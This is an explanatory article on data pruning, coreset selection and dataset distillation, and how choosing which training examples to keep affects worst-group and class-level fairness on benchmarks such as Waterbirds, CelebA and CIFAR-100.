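# Data pruning and dataset distillation for removing harmful examples and building fairer training sets

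## What does it mean to prune or condense a training set, and how is fairness measured?

A machine-learning classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples (such as photographs), each labeled with the right answer. Bigger training sets usually make better classifiers, but they require more storage and computation, so researchers look for ways to shrink them. Data pruning deletes examples, coreset selection picks a small subset (a coreset) that represents the whole, and dataset distillation computes a few artificial examples that stand in for all the real ones.

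Researchers have mostly judged a smaller training set by the average accuracy of the model trained on it, which can hide failures on small groups. If one person in a hundred belongs to a group, a model can fail on every member of that group and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The choice of which examples to keep can determine whether the model works for such a group. It can also fix a model that served the group badly when trained on all the data.

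### What each method outputs

One example is Waterbirds, a small image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The classifier must label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can score well by using the background and ignoring the bird. A feature like this, which correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it, is called spurious. Class and background divide the data into four groups. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), these contain 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds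 on water and 56 waterbirds on land, for a total of 4,795 images.

Data pruning keeps a subset of the training examples and leaves them unchanged. Pruning Waterbirds to 40% of its training set, for example, leaves 1,918 photographs with their original pixels and labels. *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the goal as finding a subset S of the training set T such that a model trained on S has nearly the same expected loss on new data as a model trained on T. The paper reports the pruning ratio, 1 − |S|/|T|, while other papers report the kept fraction, |S|/|T|, so "25%" can mean either that a quarter of the data was removed or that only a quarter was kept.

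A coreset also consists of real photographs, but the method selects the subset as a whole and may weight the examples in it. One photograph of a gull over the sea might count forty times because forty similar ones are gone. The idea comes from problems like clustering and regression, where a proof can guarantee that solving the small weighted problem nearly solves the large one. Neural networks lack the mathematical structure that such proofs need. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) remark that the guarantees available for networks rest on very conservative stand-ins, and they prefer to treat the usefulness of coresets as an empirical question. Researchers also use the terms loosely. He and colleagues use "dataset pruning" and "coreset selection" as synonyms, and *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri,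 Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "coreset" for subsets chosen by ranking examples one by one, which is pruning in the stricter sense.

Distillation outputs pictures that nobody took. At ten images per class, a distilled Waterbirds would consist of 20 synthetic images, every pixel of them the result of an optimisation. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, give the standard formulation, which has two levels:

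S\* = argmin over S of L_T(θ_S), where θ_S = argmin over θ of L_S(θ)

The inner problem trains a model, with parameters θ, on the synthetic set S. The outer problem adjusts S until that model has a low loss L_T on the real data. Solving this directly takes too much computation, so practical methods match statistics of the real and synthetic data that are easier to compute. The synthetic set is much smaller than a pruned set usually is. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a synthetic set with ten images per class has 100 images, or 0.2% as many.

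The form of the output matters for fairness. After pruning, anyone with group labels can count how many of the 56 waterbirds on land remain. A synthetic image summarises many real ones, and Moslemi and colleagues point out that this can blur the distinctions between groups, which also undermines later training methods that need each example's group label.

### Scoring the examples

Pruning usually follows a recipe that Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, set out in four steps for a simple linear classifier. Train a preliminary model for a short time. Use it to score every example. Keep the part of the ranking that the budget allows. Then train a new model to completion on what remains. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, write the third step as

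D_s = {x : A(x) ≥ quantile(A, s)}

where A is the score and s the fraction to delete. On Waterbirds with s = 0.6, that means 4,795 scores, a sort, and the deletion of the 2,877 lowest.

Dharmasiri and colleagues compare keeping the highest-scoring examples with keeping the lowest-scoring ones, keeping those nearest the median, and sampling from 50 bins spread over the whole range of scores. Sorscher and colleagues found, in theory and then on CIFAR-10, that it is better to keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce. With little data, the model has not yet learned the basics, and outliers interfere with learning them.

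Even with the same score, results can change with class quotas and the length of the final training. Sorscher and colleagues found that every score they tried on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, made class imbalance worse, so they imposed partial balance. Dharmasiri and colleagues take equal numbers from each class where possible. They also hold the number of training steps fixed, so a model trained on 2% of Waterbirds makes 5,000 passes over its data, while one trained on the full set makes 100. This isolates the effect of the data but saves no computation in the final run.

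As for the scores themselves, EL2N, which Paul and colleagues introduced, is the length of the model's error vector early in training:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) lists the model's probabilities for the classes, y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and E is an average over training runs from different starting weights (ten in the paper). Suppose the preliminary model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.8 of being a landbird and 0.2 of being a waterbird. The true label is (0, 1), so the error vector is (0.8, −0.8) and its length is √(0.64 + 0.64) ≈ 1.13. A landbird in a forest that the model classifies correctly with probability 0.95 scores about 0.07. The score is highest for confident mistakes, and with two classes it cannot exceed √2, about 1.41. With more classes, it also depends on how the misplaced probability is divided among the wrong classes. Putting 0.8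 on a single wrong class again gives 1.13, but putting 0.4 on each of two wrong classes gives 0.98.

EL2N is a cheap stand-in for GraNd, the average length of the gradient that an example contributes to training, E ‖∇_w ℓ(x, y)‖₂, where ℓ is the loss and w the weights. Paul and colleagues prove that leaving an example out of a training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times that length. This is an upper bound. A low score does mean that the example matters little at that step, but a high score need not mean that it matters much, because large gradients can cancel one another. People who call high scorers "important" are reading the bound in the wrong direction. (Paul and colleagues also withdrew an earlier claim that GraNd works before any training has taken place; it came from a software bug.)

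The forgetting score needs a longer training run. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a moment when the model misclassifies an example that it had classified correctly just before. If acc_t is 1 when the model is right at time t and 0 otherwise,

F(x) = number of times t at which acc_t > acc_(t+1)

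To save computation, each example is checked only when it comes up in a training batch. An image with the record wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right has two forgetting events, because the model went from right to wrong twice. When images are sorted by how often they were forgotten, an image the model never learns counts as forgotten infinitely often. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the images were never forgotten in any of five runs once the model had learned them. On MNIST, a much simpler set of handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%.

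Dynamic uncertainty, from He and colleagues, measures how much the model wavers. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to the true class after epoch k, an epoch being one pass through the data. Over a window of J epochs, the uncertainty is the standard deviation

U_k(x) = √[ Σ (p_(k+j) − p̄)² / (J − 1) ], summing over j = 0, …, J − 1

with p̄ the mean of p within the window. The final score averages U_k over all windows in the run. With a window of three epochs and probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.4 and U_k is 0.2; He and colleagues use ten epochs. They keep the images with the highest averages, so they drop what the model learned at once and also what it never learned. The score needs a complete training run on the full dataset, an expense that *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) sets out to avoid.

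The last of the common scores does without the preliminary classifier. Sorscher and colleagues take a network that someone has already trained without labels, use it to turn each image into a vector z (an embedding), and group the vectors into clusters by the k-means algorithm. The difficulty of an image is the cosine distance to the nearest cluster centre c_i:

d(x) = min over i of [1 − cos(z, c_i)]

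An image close to a cluster centre is typical and counts as easy. If the images have class labels, the average embedding of each class can replace the cluster centres.

These scores can lead to opposite decisions about the same image. Suppose the model gives an image's true class a probability of 0.05 in every epoch. EL2N is then 1.34, close to its maximum, and the forgetting score is infinite, so a method that keeps hard examples will keep the image. But dynamic uncertainty is zero, so He and colleagues' method will remove it. The right choice depends on why the model keeps getting the image wrong.

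### What makes an example harmful

The simplest reason is a wrong label. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds itself contains some, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version with corrected labels as well. Difficulty scores are decent detectors of this kind of harm. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the images with false labels became the most forgotten, and not one of them was unforgettable. Paul and colleagues trained on a sliding window of the EL2N ranking and got their best accuracy by leaving out roughly the 500 highest scorers; the more labels they corrupted, the more of the top they had to leave out. Among the images that He and colleagues' method removed was a cowboy boot with the label "buckle". (There was a buckle in the picture, a small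 one.)

A correctly labeled example can still lower the model's accuracy on one group of people. This harm depends on the group and on the rest of the training set, so inspecting the example alone will not reveal it. Detecting it requires an estimate of how the model would behave without the example, which is called the example's influence.

Training examples can also cause harm through a spurious feature, even when each one is correctly labelled. A photograph of a gull over the sea is a good example of a waterbird, but a model trained on 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land learns to treat water as a sign of a waterbird. Because the problem is the proportions, deleting several hundred of the photographs on water might help a lot, though deleting any single one achieves nothing. Dharmasiri and colleagues call examples that fit the correlation "bias-aligning" and those that break it "bias-conflicting".

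Finally, an example can be harmful because of what it contains, such as a slur or a pornographic image scraped from the web. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that web-scale data is noisy and often low quality, and cite a 2021 paper by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe whose title lists misogyny, pornography and malignant stereotypes. An offensive example may have the right label and not reduce accuracy for anyone, and none of the difficulty scores measures offensiveness.

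A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse. A model that relies on backgrounds makes the same large error on a landbird in a forest mislabelled "waterbird" as on a real waterbird that Sagawa and colleagues pasted onto a forest, because both images show forests and have the label "waterbird". EL2N cannot separate the two, so removing the highest-scoring examples to clean up the labels also removes some of the group of 56. Paul and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman's theoretical work on when a model has to memorise the only representative of a subpopulation to classify similar examples correctly, and they advise caution about excluding high-scoring examples without a validation set to check the result.

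### Measures of fairness

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, min over g of acc(g). Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, and its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The network classified nearly every training image correctly in every group, so training accuracy could not have revealed the problem.

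If a dataset has no group labels, fairness can be measured across classes instead. Vysogorets and colleagues compute the recall of each class, which is the share of its examples that the model labels correctly. They report the lowest recall (worst-class accuracy), the difference between the highest and the lowest, and the standard deviation. The last two measure spread, so they can improve just because the model gets worse at its best class.

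Demographic parity takes no account of whether predictions are correct. The demographic parity difference is the largest gap between groups in how often the model gives a particular answer:

DPD = max over a, b of |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|

where Ŷ is the prediction and A the group attribute, such as sex. It suits cases where the answer itself is a benefit, like a loan. The equalized-odds difference compares people whose true label is the same. Moslemi and colleagues define it as

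EOD = max over y, a, b of |P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = b)|

so it is 0 when the model is right equally often for every group within each true class. (With three or more classes this is a little weaker than equalized odds proper, which also requires the groups to have the same pattern of mistakes.)

The measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, one version of a classifier is trained on all the data and another on a pruned set. Both sort the same 1,000 test portraits into "old" and "young".

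| Group | Test images | Correct, full data | Correct, pruned | Labelled "old", full data | Labelled "old", pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old women | 400 | 344 (86%) | 384 (96%) | 344 | 384 |
| Young women | 400 | 336 (84%) | 376 (94%) | 64 | 24 |
| Old men | 100 | 78 (78%) | 58 (58%) | 78 | 58 |
| Young men | 100 | 84 (84%) | 64 (64%) | 16 | 36 |

Pruning raises average accuracy from 84.2% to 88.2%, but worst-group accuracy falls from 78% to 58%. The demographic parity difference stays at 4 points because the classifier labels 408 of 800 women (51%) and 94 of 200 men (47%) "old" both before and after pruning. The pruned classifier makes 20 more mistakes on old men and 20 more on young men, and these cancel in the count of "old" labels. The equalized-odds difference, which here is the accuracy gap between old women and old men, rises from 8 points to 38.

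Bias level describes a dataset, so it needs no trained model. Dharmasiri and colleagues define it as

bias level = max over y, a of P(a|y) / P(a)

which compares how common a spurious feature is within a class with how common it is overall. A value of 1 means that class and feature are independent. In Waterbirds 95.0% of the waterbirds have a water background against 25.9% of all images, and 0.950 / 0.259 gives the 3.67 that Dharmasiri and colleagues report.

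Bias levels are hard to compare across datasets because the ratio for a feature can never exceed 1/P(a). For water backgrounds in Waterbirds, the maximum is 3.86. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, has a bias level of 1.62, which is close to the maximum of 1.72 for the feature behind it (being female). Class quotas also change the bias level. A random tenth of Waterbirds with equal numbers of each class has a bias level of 1.87, about half the original, although about 95% of the waterbirds are still over water. The level falls only because waterbirds, and therefore water backgrounds, make up a larger share of the sample.

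### The benchmark datasets

Five image datasets recur in this literature. Waterbirds is the smallest, and its spurious correlation is artificial. The correlation in CelebA is real. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, the spurious feature is sex, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. CIFAR10-S is CIFAR-10 with most images in five classes turned grey and most in the other five left in colour, so that colour becomes a clue to the class. UTKFace holds over 20,000 faces, which Moslemi and colleagues sort into three age classes, with four racial groups as the protected attribute. The task in BFFHQ is to label faces as young or old. In each class, 99.5% of the training images show one sex (women for young, men for old), which leaves about 96 exceptions among 19,200 images.

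CIFAR10-S is a family of datasets that differ in how each class is split between colour and grey images, so a fairness gap measured on it is hard to interpret without knowing the split. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), which introduced CIFAR10-S, used a 95 to 5 split. *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021) used 80 to 20, and Moslemi and colleagues use 90 to 10.

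### The group mix of the test set, and noise

Pruning improved the accuracy of the portrait classifier above by four points on a test set with four times as many women as men. But on a test set with 250 images from each of the four groups, the same pruned model does worse than the unpruned one, with average accuracy falling from 83.0% to 78.0%.

Real models show differences this large. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a model with standard training on CelebA has an average accuracy of 95.3% when the groups have their training proportions and 81.2% when all four count equally. Its accuracy on the worst group is 44.9%. For Waterbirds, the figures are 98.1%, 88.1% and 70.7%.

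Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave the Waterbirds test set a different mix from its training set, with half of each class on land and half on water. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average, so a model could misclassify every one of them and lose only 1.2 points. Dharmasiri and colleagues weight their averages in the same way. Moslemi and colleagues report accuracy on test sets with balanced groups, where every group counts equally. Accuracy in a pruning paper and accuracy in a distillation paper may therefore be different quantities.

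Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set because small groups give noisy measurements. If the true accuracy on a group is p and the test set holds n of its members, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points at 60% accuracy. With the training set's proportions, there would have been fewer than 70 such images and a standard error of about 6 points. Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so more can be created for small groups. CelebA consists of real photographs, and its test set has only 180 blond men. At 45% accuracy, their standard error is 3.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way. Results also vary between training runs, by ±5.3 points for the 44.9% above and ±0.12 for the 95.3% average. A gain of three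 or four points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

Noise also biases metrics that pick out an extreme, because it pushes them in one direction. The UTKFace test set has 1,200 images for twelve combinations of age and race, an average of 100 each. If a perfectly fair model were right 70% of the time in each combination, chance alone would put about 9 points between the best and worst of the four racial groups within one age class. The equalized-odds difference then takes the largest such gap over three age classes. Moslemi and colleagues average over ten training runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in training but not the sampling error in the test images, since all ten runs use the same ones.

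A group's accuracy is an average over the examples in it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* tested the effect of changing the make-up of the smallest group between training and testing, for instance by having the waterbirds on land belong to different species. A competing method, PDE, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

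## Which examples and groups do standard pruning methods drop?

In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues ran the first check on whether pruning hurts some classes more than others. They trained a network on all of ImageNet and again on only the 80% of images that a score ranked hardest, then compared the two models on each of the 1,000 classes. They used three scores: EL2N, the distance to the nearest cluster centre, and memorization, which measures how much more likely a model is to get an example right when that example is in its training set. Accuracy on most classes hardly changed. The classes that started with the lowest accuracy lost more than the others, though Sorscher and colleagues describe this effect as small.

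This test was easy to pass because it deleted only a fifth of the data and the classes were partly balanced. Sorscher and colleagues report that on ImageNet they kept at least half the images each class would have had if all classes had shrunk equally. When 80% of the data is kept, that is at least 40% of a class's original images. Without this balancing, pruning by score would leave the classes uneven, because some ImageNet classes consist almost entirely of high-scoring images and others almost entirely of low-scoring ones.

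According to Vysogorets and colleagues, *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote et al., 2023) found that EL2N pruning raises accuracy on the classes that do poorly with the full dataset when it keeps 80 to 90% of the data. This is plausible because EL2N pruning deletes examples the model already gets right, most of which belong to easy classes, so hard classes end up with a larger share of the data. But the result covers only one pruning score and light pruning.

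### Whole classes can disappear

Vysogorets and colleagues then tested more methods and much smaller subsets. They compared EL2N, GraNd, forgetting, dynamic uncertainty, random deletion, and a coreset method that picks examples spread across the embedding space. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes with 500 training images each), ImageNet, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Dynamic uncertainty arguably had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on every measure of equality between classes. Keeping 10% of CIFAR-100 would leave 50 images per class if the cuts were even, but dynamic uncertainty left some classes with none. A model never predicts a class missing from its training data, so its accuracy on that class is zero, though one such class in 100 barely changes the average.

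When only a small fraction of the data was kept, dynamic uncertainty removed the most images from classes on which the full-data model had low accuracy, while the other methods tended to remove the most from easy classes. This is probably because dynamic uncertainty also discards images that the model never learns. In a class that the model learns poorly, these will include many correctly labelled images.

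Methods that favour large errors have a different weakness. The table gives worst-class accuracy from the audit, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and kept fraction | Random | GraNd | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 33.0 (68.2) | 39.0 (69.3) | 33.3 (69.4) |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 30.1 (64.8) | 31.7 (58.5) | 34.0 (65.2) |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 24.7 (59.1) | 12.3 (40.4) | 26.3 (56.1) |
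| TinyImageNet, 80% | 17.3 (59.7) | 15.8 (60.0) | 15.2 (60.2) |
| TinyImageNet, 50% | 10.0 (53.6) | 12.4 (48.7) | 9.5 (48.1) |
| TinyImageNet, 30% | 8.7 (47.8) | 1.0 (30.4) | 1.0 (25.9) |

Training on the full data gives 35.8 (70.0) on CIFAR-100 and 17.8 (61.6) on TinyImageNet. With 80% of CIFAR-100 kept, GraNd beats the full dataset on the worst class by three points, which fits what Pote and colleagues saw. This gain is weak evidence, however, because Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half of the test images for validation, which leaves about 50 per class on CIFAR-100 and a standard error of nearly 7 points. With 80% of TinyImageNet kept, all three methods fall slightly below the full dataset.

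The losses at 30% are much larger. On CIFAR-100, GraNd's worst-class accuracy is half that of random deletion, and on TinyImageNet both scores reduce worst-class accuracy to 1%. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) identifies one cause: when the budget is small, keeping high-error examples can discard easy classes, whose errors are consistently low. Forgetting leaves more even class sizes than GraNd or EL2N at small kept fractions, which may be why it holds up better on CIFAR-100. *RCAP* adds that the problem persists in newer "dynamic" methods, which choose a different subset in each epoch. These methods nearly preserve average accuracy but often do poorly on hard classes and minority groups.

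Class quotas can prevent pruning from removing an entire class, but not from removing a group within a class. For example, a subset of the Waterbirds dataset could be half waterbirds and still contain no images of waterbirds on land.

### Which scores pick out bias-conflicting examples

Dharmasiri and colleagues ran the most extensive study of groups within classes, balancing the classes in every subset as far as the data allowed. They used ten datasets with known spurious features. Eight contain images: Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured handwritten digits, three versions of UrbanCars (city cars and country cars with misleading backgrounds, objects or both), MetaShift (cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors) and NICO-spurious (six classes in six settings). The other two contain text. In CivilComments, models separate toxic comments from neutral ones, and the spurious feature is a mention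 of a group such as women, Muslims or Black people. In MultiNLI, models classify how two sentences relate, and words like "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

They ranked the examples by five scores. Three of these, EL2N, forgetting and "uncertainty", come from a model trained on the dataset. Uncertainty here means the entropy of the predicted probabilities, not variation between epochs. The other two scores are the example's distance to the nearest cluster centre and its distance to the average of its class, both measured in the embedding space of a pretrained network.

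Dharmasiri and colleagues first measured how well each score detects bias-conflicting examples, using average precision. They ranked the examples from highest score to lowest and, at each bias-conflicting example, calculated what share of the examples up to and including that one were bias-conflicting. Average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the share of bias-conflicting examples in the dataset.

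EL2N and uncertainty were substantially better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison. Forgetting reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random order, and 13.8% against 5.0% on the version of UrbanCars with misleading objects (UrbanCars-C). Its advantage was smaller on MetaShift, at 35.9% against 30.4%. These scores work as detectors because networks tend to learn simple cues like backgrounds before they learn the shape of a bird, so examples that contradict the cue have large errors early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows the effect on individual Waterbirds images, whose EL2N scores change markedly when the backgrounds are removed.

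The embedding distances contained much less information about bias. Distance to the class average had an average precision of 5.2% on UrbanCars-C and 37.3% on CivilComments, compared with 5.0% and 38.2% for a random order. Training the embedding network further on each dataset raised the average precision of this distance to 6.8% on UrbanCars-C and 45.8% on CivilComments. Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that embedding scores carry less risk of accidentally making a dataset more biased. However, the two families of scores gave signals of similar strength on CelebA, MultiNLI and the version of UrbanCars with both misleading features.

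A good detector can lower or raise the bias of a subset, depending on which end of its ranking is kept. When 10% of UrbanCars-C is kept, the examples with the highest EL2N scores have a bias level of 1.54, those with the lowest have 2.0, and a random subset has 1.92. With two equally large classes, the maximum is 2, which a subset reaches only if one kind of object never appears with the opposite class. The lowest-scoring tenth therefore has almost no exceptions of at least one kind. If exceptions are equally common in both classes, a level of 1.54 means that they make up about 23% of the subset, compared with 5% of the original data.

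Pruning by cluster-distance score produces similar bias levels whether it keeps the highest- or lowest-scoring examples. The subsets of UrbanCars-C have bias levels of 1.92 to 1.93, and those of Waterbirds 1.89 to 2.00, compared with 1.87 for a random tenth.

### Worst-group accuracy with 40% of the data

Dharmasiri and colleagues then trained a new model on each subset. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for models trained on random subsets and on the hardest and easiest examples by EL2N score.

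| Dataset | Random, 40% kept | Hardest, 40% | Easiest, 40% | Random, 5% kept | Hardest, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 31.9 |
| UrbanCars-C (objects) | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| UrbanCars-A (both) | 16.8 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 6.2 |
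| NICO-spurious | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 66.6 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 32.5 | 3.2 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 47.2 | 40.0 |

When pruning keeps 40% of the data, training on the hardest examples works better on six datasets than training on a random subset, equally well on one and worse on three. Training on the easiest examples works worse than a random subset on every dataset except CelebA.

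The group sizes in Waterbirds show why selection can have such a large effect there. A class-balanced subset of 40% has 959 birds of each kind. If chosen at random, it would include about 48 of the 184 landbirds on water and 48 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If EL2N ranked every bias-conflicting image above the rest, the hardest subset would contain all 240 of them and the easiest would contain none. The real ranking doesn't separate them perfectly, so the actual counts lie between these extremes, but the difference in training data is still large.

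Some of the smaller gains in the table may be noise, since the results have no error bars. Every UrbanCars-C figure is a multiple of 0.4, which suggests that the worst group has 250 test images. The two-point lead for the hardest examples would then be a difference of five images.

A subset's bias level also poorly predicts how the model will perform. Dharmasiri and colleagues used cluster distance to choose four subsets, each a tenth of Waterbirds, and all four have bias levels between 1.89 and 2.00. Yet worst-group accuracy is 23.9% with the easiest images, 40.8% with the hardest and 55.9% with those nearest the median. Which members of each group are in the subset must therefore matter too.

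### Why CelebA and CivilComments go the other way

When 40% of CelebA is kept, training on the easiest examples gives more than twice the worst-group accuracy of training on the hardest. The CelebA results are noisy. Worst-group accuracy with a random subset is 47.2% with 5% of the data, 75.6% with 10%, 58.9% with 40% and 73.3% with 60%. But the easiest examples beat the hardest at all four sizes, by 11 to 41 points, so the reversal is probably real.

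Class balancing may explain this. The training set has only about 24,300 blond people, but a subset with 40% of the data, split evenly between blond and non-blond people, would need more than 32,000. Every subset of this size therefore contains all the blond people, including all 1,387 blond men, and the score only affects which non-blond people are kept. The hardest of these are the ones the preliminary model mistakes for blond, presumably many with light brown hair. A new model trained on them will predict "blond" less often, which hurts accuracy most for blond men because being male already makes that prediction less likely. The easiest non-blond people have clearly dark hair, so a model trained on them can predict "blond" much more often.

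The accuracy figures fit this account. Average accuracy falls from 94.9% with the hardest examples to 88.0% with the easiest, as we would expect if the second model calls too many people blond. The group with the lowest accuracy, at 79.0%, can no longer be blond men, because the test set has 180 of them and no whole number out of 180 rounds to 79.0%.

On CivilComments, training on either the easiest or the hardest examples by EL2N score gives worse results than training on a random subset, and the results from the hardest examples deteriorate sharply as the subset shrinks. A model trained on the hardest 10% has an average accuracy of 10.0%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, so it has learned something close to the opposite of the task. This can happen because the hardest neutral comments are those the preliminary model rates as toxic, and the hardest toxic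 comments are those it rates as neutral. A new model trained only on these can fit them by reversing the usual signs of toxicity. Comments near the median of the ranking don't have this problem, and a tenth of the data drawn from there gives a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, slightly better than the 77.9% from a random tenth.

### Very small subsets

With 5% of the data, training on the hardest examples beats training on a random subset on only two of the ten datasets. On Waterbirds, the 480 hardest photographs give a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 40.5% for a random 480. With 240 photographs, the random subset does better, at 44.7% compared with 31.9%. The hardest examples still give the lowest bias level of any selection policy at these sizes.

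One reason, from Sorscher and colleagues' theory, is that a model with little data needs typical examples to learn the basics. Another, from earlier work that Dharmasiri and colleagues cite, is that the hardest examples leave large parts of the data unrepresented. But a shortage of examples can't fully explain the problem. Keeping the hardest examples helps only when they make up more than about 10% of Waterbirds (some 480 photographs) and more than about 40% of CivilComments (over 100,000 comments). How unusual those examples are must therefore matter too.

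Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, studied extreme pruning more closely, but measured only average accuracy. They scored examples from a synthetic ten-class dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10 by EL2N and by forgetting, then removed increasing amounts of data until almost none was left. Removing about 40% of the synthetic data, 90% of MNIST or 40% of CIFAR-10 barely reduced accuracy. But random deletion did nearly as well at those levels, trailing the scores by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other two datasets.

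When very little data remained, random subsets worked best. Freese and Theunissen then reversed the rankings, so that the examples scored as least important were kept longest. At extreme budgets, this worked better than keeping the examples scored as most important, but not as well as choosing at random. They explain that an example's redundancy depends on what else is in the dataset. If a dataset has a hundred near-identical photographs of a gull over the sea, any one of them is redundant while the other 99 remain, so all of them get low scores. A method that deletes the lowest-scoring examples removes the whole hundred, and the model then has no typical gull to learn from. Random deletion down to 5% would leave about five. The scores are also fixed before any deletion, so the last copy keeps its low score even though it has become valuable.

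Wrong labels make the hardest subsets even worse. Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training examples false labels, and accuracy fell sharply as they pruned in the usual order, because both scores rank mislabelled examples among the hardest and keep them until last. Pruning the hardest examples first initially raised accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N came close to an ideal method that is given the list of false labels and removes those examples first. A 30% error rate is high, and the false labels were random, whereas people who label real images tend to confuse similar classes. The experiments also don't show how the reversed order affects small groups, whose members often score as high as mislabelled examples.

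When only a small share of the data is kept, choosing the easiest examples can give high average accuracy but poor worst-group accuracy. At 5% of Waterbirds, the easiest examples give an average accuracy of 94.8%, compared with 95.3% for a random subset and 85.2% for the hardest examples. Their worst-group accuracy is 24.8%, the lowest of the three.

### Equal groups, and dropping the hardest 3%

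If bias were the only problem, choosing equal numbers from each group would solve it. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this by using group labels, which the other methods don't use, to build subsets with groups as nearly equal as the data allowed. They chose the members of each group at random. With 5% of Waterbirds, or 240 photographs, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, about twice that of an ordinary random subset of the same size.

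They then kept the group counts fixed and changed only which members of each group to include. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, worst-group accuracy with the hardest members was comparable to or lower than with random members, and lower than with the easiest members. All three kinds of subset have the same bias level, so the difference must come from the examples themselves. The hardest members include mislabelled images and images too odd to teach the model much about the rest. In a group with only a few dozen places, such images replace typical members.

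This matters for methods that look for minority examples by their high loss and then give them extra weight in training. Even if such a method finds the right group, the members with the highest loss may be the least useful to emphasise.

Paul and colleagues had improved average accuracy by dropping the examples with the highest EL2N scores, and Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether this also improves worst-group accuracy. They discarded the top-scoring 3% of examples and kept the hardest of the rest. Bias levels rose because some of the discarded images were bias-conflicting. Worst-group accuracy still improved in the settings where keeping the highest-scoring examples had failed badly, which were those that kept 2% or 5% of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, or 2%, 5% or 10% of MetaShift.

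The cut could easily remove too many examples from a small group, since 3% of Waterbirds is 144 images and the whole training set has only 240 bias-conflicting ones. Sampling from every level of difficulty can also limit the damage. With 5% of Waterbirds kept, it gives a worst-group accuracy of 51.1%, compared with 31.9% for keeping the hardest examples. Keeping the images nearest the median is less dependable. With 10% kept, it gives 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for keeping the hardest.

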